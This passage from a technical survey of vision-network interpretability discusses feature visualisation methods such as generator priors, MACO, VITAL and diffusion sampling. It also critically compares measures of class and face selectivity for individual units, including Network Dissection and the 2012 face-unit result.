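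A further problem was that the images for a class all looked alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, every image was a close-up against green, much like the photographs that excited the unit most, although the class contains many other views. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, changed the update of the code *h* to

$$
h\leftarrow h+\epsilon_1\big(R(h)-h\big)+\epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial\log P_c}{\partial h}+\text{noise}
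$$

*R* is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore corrupted codes, so *R*(*h*) − *h* points towards more typical codes. The middle term raises the probability of the class, and the noise keeps the search moving between different images. The first version with a separate autoencoder was hardly better than the old method. A version that used the generator as part of the autoencoder gave much more varied images.

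Nguyen and colleagues also used this formula to interpret the earlier methods. With only the middle term, every image is equally acceptable, which explains the noise. Decay is equivalent to a prior in which each pixel follows a bell curve around its average.

### What the unit contributes and what the prior contributes

A stronger prior gives a more recognisable image, but less of what is recognisable comes from the unit. Suppose that a channel responds only to dogs' snouts. Its activation is the same whether the snout appears on a grey background or belongs to a complete dog on a lawn, so the prior alone determines the rest of the image. A weak prior leaves the rest grey or noisy. A strong prior, such as a generator trained on photographs, adds the dog and perhaps the lawn, because snouts in photographs are attached to dogs.

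*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained images to photographs from the dataset. Near the photographic end, the original problem returns, because things that usually occur together also occur together in the synthetic image. Nguyen and colleagues argued that grass in an image synthesised for the "lawn mower" unit is evidence that the unit responds to grass. This would be decent evidence with a weak prior, but it is weaker with their generator, which could have learned from the photographs to put grass under lawn mowers.

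They tested whether the generator itself biased the images. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. The copies were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first network, had their colour channels switched for the second, and were blurred for the third. They then used the same generator to synthesise images for units in all three networks. The images for the altered classes were cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, while those for ordinary classes usually looked normal.

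Nguyen and colleagues also experimented with classes such as "tabby cat", whose synthesised images showed patches of fur rather than a whole cat. Only 3% of the training photographs for that class showed the whole animal in a standard pose. When they moved such photographs into a separate class and retrained the network, the images synthesised for the new class's unit showed whole cats.

These tests rule out the worst case, in which the generator produces the same sort of image whatever the unit has learned. They don't show that every part of an image matters to the unit. Researchers can check that separately by editing the image and measuring the activation again. In one example from the 2019 survey, images synthesised to make a captioning network produce a caption about a bird on a branch contained branches but no birds. This suggested that the network didn't need a bird in the image to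 mention one, and the researchers confirmed it by erasing the bird from a real photograph and finding that the caption still mentioned a bird.

The way researchers choose settings adds to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit. A recognisable image therefore doesn't show that the method has found what excites the unit most.

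### Units with several kinds of preferred image

The pooling example above showed how one starting image can hide half of what a unit responds to. In practice the program may also mix the possibilities, for instance by drawing red skin in one corner and green skin in another. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, chose the starting images so as to separate them. For a class unit, the procedure is:

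1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record their fc7 activations.
2. Reduce each list of 4,096 activations to 50 numbers and then to a point on a plane, so that similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten averages.

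The images synthesised for the "bell pepper" unit showed a single red pepper, groups of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for the "grocery store" unit showed rows of produce, a cashier and a shop front. For some of the produce images, the network's top label was "custard apple" or "fig", and "grocery store" came second. For hidden units, the procedure starts from the 1,000 validation images that activate the unit most. Deeper units appeared to respond to more varied images than shallow ones.

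The averages supply much of the colour and layout, so this is also a strong prior. Because the procedure always returns ten clusters, ten pictures do not prove that a unit responds to ten things. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to suppress repeated fragments by first drawing one blurred object and then refining the centre more than the edges. This suits the usual composition of ImageNet photographs, but it would also produce a single central object for a unit that responds to crowds.

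*Feature Visualization* gets variety without starting from photographs by optimising several images together, with a reward for differences in which channels are active together at the same positions. For one channel of GoogLeNet, a single image showed the top of a dog's head with eyes. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the channel responds to fur texture instead, and the photographs that excited the channel most included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another channel, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. The reward can also create meaningless differences, such as stray eyes.

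### Fixing the magnitudes

The Fourier method worked well on older networks but badly on newer ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the images it produced for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet and adjusts only the phases. The program can move the light and dark bands but can't make fine patterns stronger than they are in an average photograph. They chose to adjust the phases because experiments had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

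MACO requires every image to contain the average amount of every frequency, so the image must include some texture even if it doesn't affect the unit. MACO therefore averages the gradients over the whole run and makes pixels transparent if they had little effect on the unit.

Fel and colleagues evaluated 500 class images for each of three networks. For a ResNet, six other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. MACO images were also closer to photographs on two distance measures, although one gain was small. In a test with 174 people, MACO images of class units helped participants more than Fourier images did.

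The scores depend on how other networks respond to an image, so an accurate image of an odd cue that only one network had learned would score badly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their measurements on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, show that making images more realistic has a drawback.

| Method | Distance from photographs of the class | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 5.12 |
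| without transparency | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| also without random crops | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| also without added noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the score and made the images look less like photographs. However, MACO beats the Fourier method on both score and realism, so a well-chosen constraint can improve realism without lowering the activation.

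Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to draw the six units that contributed most to a prediction, then checked whether the network gave the resulting image the same label as the original photograph. The labels matched for 92% of images with ResNet-50 but only 11% with a vision transformer. Drawing features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units raised the transformer's figure to 99% but lowered ResNet-50's to 83%. Some agreement is expected because the method selects units that favour the label, but the transformer's 11% shows that high activations in a few units need not reproduce a decision.

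### Matching activations instead of maximising them

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with matching to real photographs. Its program collects reference photographs, records how strongly each channel in a few layers responds across their positions, and adjusts the synthetic image until it produces the same spread of values in each channel.

The program compares two spreads by sorting the values in each and matching them in order, smallest with smallest. Suppose that a channel has the values 0, 0, 1 and 9 at four positions of a reference photograph, and 2, 7, 3 and 8 in the synthetic image. The targets for the synthetic values are then 0, 1, 0 and 9, and the average squared error is (4 + 36 + 9 + 1)/4 = 12.5. Most of the error comes from the 7, a second strong response where the photograph had only one. The method therefore penalises the repeated fragments that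 maximisation encourages, unless the photographs contain repetitions too.

For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, and the program weights each earlier activation by its estimated contribution to the unit. Without this weighting, the image synthesised for a unit that responds to birds' beaks might show grass, since grass often appears behind birds.

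Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They report that VITAL's images were easier to understand, by quantitative measures and in user studies, but that it failed on complex spatial arrangements. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce an image for a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and two to three minutes for a hidden unit.

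For hidden units, the clearer images can miss features that excite the unit but don't appear in the top patches, because the program optimises for whatever those patches have in common. If the top patches all show dogs, nothing steers the image towards the flowers that earlier, cruder images had partly revealed.

### Sampling from a distribution of images

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection to maximisation that, even with a good prior, the highest-scoring image can be unlike any ordinary one. Decay, for example, amounts to assuming that all 154,587 pixel values follow bell curves around zero. The most probable image is then uniform grey, but a random draw looks like static and lies about √154,587 ≈ 393 standard deviations away from the grey image.

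They propose describing a feature by the way it changes the distribution of photographs. Let *p* be that distribution and *s*(*x*) the feature's activation. They look for the distribution *q* that departs least from *p*, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while its average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

$$
q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}
$$

where β grows with the level required. The table applies the formula to three invented kinds of image.

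| Image | Share of photographs | Activation | Share of samples, β = 1 | Share of samples, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawn | 91% | 0 | 33% | 0.2% |
| dog | 9% | 3 | 66% | 7% |
| abstract pattern | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.8% | 93% |

Activation maximisation without a prior would return the pattern. With β = 1 most samples show dogs, which better reflects what the feature responds to in photographs. With β = 2 most samples show the pattern, so the user still has to choose how strongly to favour the activation.

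Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise from it in many steps. At each step they also push the image along the gradient of the feature's activation. Much like the 2016 generator method, this combines a pull towards realistic images, a pull towards the target and some noise.

They tested this on features learned from a convolutional version of DINOv3, a large vision network. For 100 features, they adjusted each method to reach about the same activation as the top four photographs, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly the images in each set of four shared a meaning, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people gave the new method an average of 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model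 with text prompts. The AI models also preferred the new method.

The ratings measure how clear the theme is, but they can't show whether it is correct, because no one knows the correct theme for these features. A diffusion model is a very strong prior, and could draw a whole dog around a snout as the older generators could. Zhou and colleagues warn that it may favour natural-looking explanations and miss patterns that matter to the network but never occur in photographs.

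## Measuring how selective a filter is for a class

Top photographs and synthetic images show what excites a unit most, but not how well its activation separates one class from all the others. Researchers have therefore proposed several numerical measures of class selectivity. The same unit can score as highly selective on one measure and barely selective on another. This is a large part of why some papers report many object detectors in hidden layers while Gale and colleagues reported none.

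### An invented unit

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. A unit has an activation of 20 for half the images in class A and for 2.5% of all other images, and 0 for the rest. It therefore responds to 500 images of A and 24,975 others.

**Precision among the top images.** In 2014, Zhou and colleagues measured precision as the share of a channel's top 60 image regions that fitted a theme named by a worker. If the theme is lamps and 50 of the 60 regions show them, the precision is 0.83. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's labels instead of workers and measured the share of the top 60 images that belong to the most common class. They took a score above 0.75 to be the earlier study's standard for an object detector. The invented unit has 25,475 images tied for first place. A random 60 of them would include about one from class A, so the unit's precision is about 0.02.

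**The class-mean index.** Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

$$
\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}
$$

Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most on average, and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 0 if all the class means are equal and 1 if only one class activates the unit. The invented unit has a mean of 10 for class A and 0.5 for the rest, so its index is 9.5/10.5, or about 0.90.

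**Recall at perfect precision** is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from any other class. A unit that scores 1 separates the class completely. Some psychologists call such a unit localist, or a "grandmother cell". The invented unit scores 0, because no image of A activates it more strongly than every image from the other classes.

**Informedness** at a given threshold is recall + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of images outside the class that fall below the threshold. A unit unrelated to the class scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The invented unit scores 0.5 + 0.975 − 1 = 0.475. Gale and colleagues tried every class and threshold for each unit and kept the highest value.

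The last column of the table shows what happens if 60 of the images in class A produce an activation of 21 instead of 20.

| Measure | Invented unit | With 60 images of A raised to 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the top 60 | about 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Class-mean index | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0 | 0.06 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Share of activating images that belong to A | 2% | 2% |

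A tiny change takes the precision from almost zero to perfect, because precision counts only the 60 top-ranked images. The index is high in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of the two means, which is about 20 to 1. But images from outside class A are 999 times as common as those from A, so even at that ratio only about 2% of the images that activate the unit are from A.

### Problems with comparing averages

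Gale and colleagues constructed further examples in which the index is misleading. A unit that responds to a single image of a large class and to nothing else has an index of 1. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but always slightly more to one class, can have an index close to 0 even though a threshold would separate that class perfectly. For example, if its activation is 0.9 for the class and 0.8 for everything else, the index is 0.1/1.7 ≈ 0.06.

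The index also often fails to single out one class. In fc7 of AlexNet, the index averaged 0.848 for each unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans. Many units in these layers have zero activation for most images, so the mean over all the other classes is low and several classes can easily exceed it.

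Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit that carries a little information about every class would score low. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. For a convolutional channel, they averaged the activation over all positions before computing the index. Averaging probably puts detectors of small objects at a disadvantage. In a 13×13 channel, for example, an activation of 100 at one position and 0 elsewhere averages less than 0.6.

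A different index compares sums instead of means. In 2018, Malakhova, in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, collected 300 images of faces, cars, dogs and objects that look like faces, and passed them through a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For each channel, she recorded the highest activation in each image and rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1. The index for a category is its share of the total:

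$$
\text{selectivity}_C=\frac{\sum_{x\in C}a(x)}{\sum_{x}a(x)}
$$

Malakhova found that channels selective for cars and face-like objects were common in the early layers. Dog-selective channels outnumbered face-selective ones, as one would expect from the ImageNet classes. Face-selective channels made up a larger share of the last few convolutional layers than of the earlier ones.

These counts are hard to interpret because the threshold for selectivity was only 0.01. With four categories of equal size, a channel that responded equally to all of them would score 0.25 for each, so a threshold of 0.01 should exclude almost nothing. The paper also states that the categories need not be equal in size, but a category with twice as many images contributes about twice as much to the total even if the channel has no preference. The differences between layers may be real, but the counts don't show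 that the channels are selective by a strict standard.

### Hidden units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They computed the measures for 233 channels in conv5, 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 units in fc7. Excluding the photographs that the network confused with other classes probably makes the units look more selective.

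No unit separated a class completely. In fc7, two thirds of the units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 units had a precision above 0.9. The table shows the units with the highest index and the highest precision in each layer. Precision here is measured on the top 100 images instead of the top 60.

| Layer | Chosen for | Unit or channel | Class-mean index | Precision, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
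| conv5 | highest index | 78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5 | highest precision | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6 | highest index | 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6 | highest precision | 1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7 | highest index | 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc7 | highest precision | 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Across all units, the correlation between the index and precision was 0.38. Maximum informedness had correlations of 0.15 or less with precision, the index, and recall at 95% precision. A paper's estimate of how many selective units a network has therefore depends heavily on the measure it uses.

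Unit 1199 in fc6 is the study's main example. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. This is a precision of 0.98, so the unit counts as a monarch detector by the 0.75 standard. But the dataset contained 1,241 correctly classified monarch images, and only 5% of them were among those 60. The unit's activation for monarchs ranged from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39, and 72 monarch images did not activate it at all.

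The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a threshold that admits only 60 images would limit even a perfect monarch detector to a recall of 5%. A fairer test is to lower the threshold until just before it admits an image of something else, and measure recall there. The highest recall any unit reached at perfect precision was 8%, by unit 255 in fc7, which also responded to monarchs. At least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarchs did.

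A single mislabelled photograph among 720,000 could ruin a unit's recall at perfect precision. Gale and colleagues therefore also measured recall at 95% precision, which allows one wrong image in 20. They found a similar pattern, so the low scores are not just the result of a few wrong images.

### Why most activating images belong to other classes

Gale and colleagues also used what they call the false alarm rate. The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, responded to monarchs as well. They report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not monarchs, and that the corresponding share was at least 96% for every unit they examined.

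In signal detection, the false alarm rate usually means the share of non-monarch images that exceed the threshold. For this unit, that share is at most 9%, because informedness equals recall minus that share and recall can't exceed 1. The 99% figure is instead the share of images above the threshold that are not monarchs, which equals 1 minus the precision and depends heavily on how rare monarchs are in the dataset.

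Suppose the unit has a recall of 0.95 and 4% of other images exceed the threshold, which gives an informedness of 0.91. The table applies these rates to the actual dataset and to one with equal numbers of monarchs and other images.

| | Actual dataset | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs above the threshold | 1,179 of 1,241 | 1,179 of 1,241 |
| Other images above the threshold | 28,812 of 720,295 | 50 of 1,241 |
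| Share of images above the threshold that are not monarchs | 96% | 4% |

The unit and the threshold are the same in both columns. In the actual dataset, more than 99.8% of non-monarch images would have to fall below the threshold for even half of the images above it to be monarchs.

The reported figure of "over 99%" also seems slightly too high. With an informedness of 0.91, non-monarchs make up the largest share of images above the threshold when recall is 1 and 9% of other images are above it. By the published counts, that would be about 64,800 other images and all 1,241 monarchs, so 98% would not be monarchs. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument.

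The high share of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that these units are unselective. The threshold that maximises informedness gives equal weight to recall and specificity, however rare the class is, so when a class is rare, many images from outside it will usually exceed the threshold. Gale and colleagues concluded that some units respond to features "weakly correlated with an object category", but "weakly" understates an informedness of 0.91, which means that monarchs exceed the threshold far more often than other images do.

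This doesn't explain the low recall at 95% precision, because that measure allows the threshold to rise as high as necessary. By that measure, none of the units could pick out most of a class's images without also admitting many others. Someone using one of these units alone to find monarchs in ImageNet would either miss most of them or have to look through thousands of other pictures.

### Network Dissection

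The measures so far test a channel only against the classes the network was trained on, but a channel might instead respond to wheels, grass or the colour red. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that compares each channel with a much larger set of concepts. The method uses Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts. Annotators marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and labelled textures and scenes for whole images. A program labelled the colours.

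The procedure for one channel is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each channel's grid of activations to the size of the annotated image, filling in the values between grid points smoothly.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold.
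5. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with those that carry the concept's label.
6. Give the channel the label of the concept that matches best, provided that the match score is above 0.04.

The match score is the intersection over union, often abbreviated to IoU:

$$
\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both the marked area and the concept}}{\text{pixels in either one}}
$$

The sums run over the whole dataset, leaving out images that have no labels of the relevant kind.

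A score of 0.04 is a lenient threshold. Suppose that a concept covers 1% of all pixels and the channel marks 0.5%. The score exceeds 0.04 once the two areas share about 0.058% of the pixels. Nearly nine tenths of the marked area can then lie outside the concept, and the channel can miss 94% of the concept. However, this overlap is more than 11 times what chance would produce, and the channel marks so little that its score would be only 0.5 even if every marked pixel lay inside the concept.

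Bau and colleagues report that a different threshold would change the number of detectors in each network but not which networks have more. The best channels score well above the 0.04 threshold. In a ResNet-152 trained to recognise scenes, one channel scored 0.29 for trains and another 0.22 for dogs.

### How many channels get a label

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba applied the method to the last convolutional layer of four networks and counted the channels labelled as object detectors.

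| Network | Trained on | Object detectors | Share of channels | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 of 256 | 19% | 21 |
| AlexNet | scenes | 81 of 256 | 32% | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 of 2,048 | 42% | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | scenes | 774 of 2,048 | 38% | 84 |

Object labels become more common with depth. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied an updated version of the method, which marks the top 1% of activations, to all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Channels in the last layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, channels matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts.

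A label can pass the threshold and still describe a channel badly, so the researchers also asked people to judge the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, describes this test. The researchers first identified the channels for which people had written a description that other raters accepted. They then showed raters the top image regions for each of these channels and asked whether a phrase described most of the regions, without revealing whether a person or the program had chosen it.

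| AlexNet layer | Channels people could describe | Of these, described as objects | Approval of people's descriptions | Approval of the program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The program did best in conv5, but raters still rejected its label there more than a quarter of the time, even though the test excluded channels that people couldn't describe. The raters saw only the top regions, so their approval is no evidence about weaker responses.

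Some errors occur because the program can only assign labels from the concepts in Broden. A channel that responds to something else gets either no label or the name of whichever concept overlaps most. For example, raters called one conv4 channel a window detector, while the program labelled it "chequered". Channel 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet scored 0.14 for airplanes but also responded to white ellipsoids, which resemble a fuselage.

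### What changes the number of detectors

The number of labelled channels depends on how the network is built and trained. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and replaced its fully connected layers, the number of different concepts rose considerably, while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts. ResNet's width, as well as its depth, may therefore contribute to its high counts.

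The training task also affects which detectors a network learns. Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles or predict sounds, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

Object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some channels changed concept during training. One matched roads before cars, and another matched roads before airplanes. Roads and runways often appear beneath these objects, so the earlier label may reflect the background. After an ImageNet network was retrained to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 channels in conv5 kept their concept. Others changed to something that looked similar, such as one that went from white dogs to waterfalls.

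Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors. Using their index on networks trained on small images, Morcos and colleagues similarly found that channels were less class-selective with batch normalisation, but carried more mutual information about the classes. Both measures of selectivity therefore fell with batch normalisation, although they are very different and often give conflicting results for individual units.

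### Labelling filters since 2025

Recent methods tend to assign several concepts to each filter. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) generate an image of the pattern a filter has learned and blend it into an ordinary input image. They pass the blended image through the network and use a trained attention module to score how relevant each concept in a fixed list is to the result. They then correlate these scores between filters in neighbouring layers to trace how a concept such as "cornered shape" might contribute to "digit 7".

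Tests of the method used 21 concepts on a three-layer network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, and 49 concepts on a five-layer network that sorts animals into carnivores and herbivores. In one example, brightening the corner of a digit raised the scores for both "cornered shape" and "digit 7".

These scores don't measure selectivity in the sense used above. The concept scores for each part of the image add up to 1, so the method assigns some concepts to every filter, even one that responds to none of them. The method also scores the whole network's response to the blended image instead of the filter's own activation, so part of a score may come from other filters. Both networks are far smaller than AlexNet, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a network with thousands of filters.

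### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

The strongest claims about object detectors concern networks that were not trained to recognise objects. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet network on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Based on workers' descriptions, 141 of the 256 channels after the last pooling step detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp channel responded most strongly to a particular kind of lamp.

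To see which objects help a network identify scenes, the researchers removed objects from photographs one by one, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network's answer changed. For bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases. The number of channels for each object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in photographs and 0.84 with how many scene categories it identifies best. The channels seem to reflect how useful an object is for the task more than how common it is.

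Bau and colleagues (2020) tested one such channel, channel 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, on new images. It had a match score of 0.09 for airplanes, although the network had learned only scene categories, such as runways and hangars. They tested how well the channel's highest activation in an image distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes, airliner and warplane, from the other classes. A threshold of 23.4 gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

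Gale and colleagues similarly tested every channel that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in one layer each of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, a GoogLeNet trained on scenes and a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. They used 100 images from each ImageNet class, including 300 images of buses. On average, buses activated each of the 49 channels more than other images did, but no channel had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. The channel with the highest match score for buses in the ImageNet GoogLeNet had no buses among its top 100 images.

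The results for individual channels vary widely. The best one in VGG-16 had an average activation of 158 for buses and 15 for other images, and 53 of its top 100 images were buses. Only 0.3% of the test images showed buses, so buses were 177 times as common in the top 100 as one would expect by chance, and those 53 images were 18% of all the bus images. Some of the apparent errors may be correct responses, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label and a street scene labelled "traffic light" could contain a bus. But this is unlikely to explain why a channel labelled "bus" had no buses in its top 100, and that channel's label is probably wrong or much too narrow.

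### What counts as a detector

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology. The strictest standard requires the unit to separate the class completely, which no hidden unit in their study did. A more moderate standard, which they consider reasonable, requires a threshold at which the unit responds to most images of the class and most of the images it responds to belong to the class. They don't measure recall at 50% precision, which would test this directly, but their results at 95% precision make it look doubtful that many units would pass.

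Network Dissection uses "detector" more loosely, to mean a channel whose strongest responses overlap with a concept by more than a set amount, or one that responds much more strongly to images with the object than to images without it. Channel 150 meets this standard, but if its recall and specificity are both 85.6%, only about 1% of the ImageNet photographs above its threshold would belong to the two airplane classes. Researchers using either definition could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether to call channel 150 an airplane detector.

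Some of the disagreement is substantive, because a unit that scores poorly for one class can still be excellent at detecting a broader category. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 equally large classes are breeds of dog, and that a unit has an activation of 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. Scored as a beagle detector, it has an informedness of 0.90, but 99% of the images that activate it are not beagles. These figures are close to those reported for the best monarch unit, yet this unit detects dogs perfectly. Measures based on ImageNet classes can therefore show that a unit is not a beagle detector, but they cannot rule out that it detects some other kind of object. Network Dissection has the advantage of including broader concepts such as "dog", but its low threshold admits many poor matches.

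Units that are poor detectors alone can still be very useful to the network. A response from the invented unit raises the odds that an image belongs to class A from 1:999 to 20:999, which is still only a 2% chance. If three such units respond, and their errors are independent, the odds rise to 8,000:999, or an 89% chance. A later layer could therefore recognise many images of class A even if no single unit detects the class reliably.

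## Face-selective units in networks never taught to recognise faces

None of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is "face", so if a hidden unit separates faces from everything else, a face label can't be the reason. Researchers have looked for such units in networks trained on photographs that happen to contain faces, networks trained on photographs without faces, and untrained networks with random weights.

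### The face-selectivity index

These studies borrow their measures from research on monkeys, whose brains contain patches of neurons that respond mainly to faces. The face-selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation for faces, *F*, with its mean activation for other objects, *O*:

$$
\text{index}=\frac{F-O}{F+O}
$$

The usual cut-off is 1/3, which a unit reaches when faces activate it twice as strongly as objects, since (2*O* − *O*)/(2*O* + *O*) = 1/3. Raman and Hosoya (2020) applied this cut-off to convolutional networks in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* used the same twofold criterion for neurons, with bodies and fruits as the objects. Many neurons in the face patches far exceed it. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports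 average indices of 0.63 and 0.64 for one such patch in two macaques, so faces produced more than four times the response to other images.

Like the class-mean index in the previous section, which has the same form, this index ignores how much the activations vary. Some studies therefore divide the difference between the means by the typical spread of the activations, a measure known as *d*′:

$$
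d'=\frac{F-O}{\sqrt{(\sigma_F^2+\sigma_O^2)/2}}
$$

Here σ<sub>F</sub> and σ<sub>O</sub> are the standard deviations for faces and objects. A unit with an activation of 100 for 2% of faces and 1% of objects, and 0 for all other images, reaches the cut-off of 1/3 but has a *d*′ of only 0.08. A unit with mean activations of 11 for faces and 10 for objects, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, has an index of 0.05 but a *d*′ of 2. Papers use the name "face-selectivity index" for both measures, so their values are not always comparable. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports the two measures separately.

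A high score on either measure doesn't show that a unit responds to faces as such. Raman and Hosoya analysed face-selective units in every layer of an AlexNet-type network, including the first, where each unit's input is a patch far too small to hold a whole face. They suggest that the standard criterion may wrongly count such simple units as face-selective because face images share certain local patterns, for example around the eyes.

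### A face unit learned from video frames

The best-known early result comes from a network trained without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained an autoencoder on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained each of the network's three stages to keep enough information to reconstruct its input while using few active responses. Nothing in this objective was specific to faces, and faces were not especially common in the frames. An automatic detector found them in fewer than 3% of the small patches the researchers sampled.

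The test set contained 13,026 photographs of faces and about 24,000 distractors from ImageNet. For each unit, Le and colleagues tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and kept the one that classified the most images correctly. The table shows the best unit in each network, along with two simpler classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| always answer "no face" | 64.8% |
| best unit in a one-layer network | 71% |
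| best unit after training without faces | 72.5% |
| best of 100,000 linear filters taken from the training images | 74% |
| best unit without the steps that even out local contrast | 78.5% |
| best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

The best unit made about half as many errors as a baseline that always answers "no face". But a single linear filter, which can only match a fixed pattern, achieved more than half of that improvement. This suggests that much of the test was easy. The faces also came from a different collection than the distractors, so a unit could have scored better by detecting differences in framing or background.

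Le and colleagues chose both the best unit and its threshold on the test images themselves, which inflates the score. Luck probably adds little. With 37,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is only 0.2 percentage points, so picking the top scorer from a million equally good units would add only about one point. It is less clear whether the unit would do as well on photographs from other sources.

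As a control, Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a detector found a face and retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter. The unit's advantage over the filter therefore depended on the faces in the training frames, even though no labels marked them.

Units in the network of Le and colleagues had limited receptive fields but did not share weights across positions, so the face-selective unit was not a filter in the sense used for convolutional networks. It still tolerated shifts, changes of size and turns of the head, although the researchers tested each of these on only ten faces or sequences of faces.

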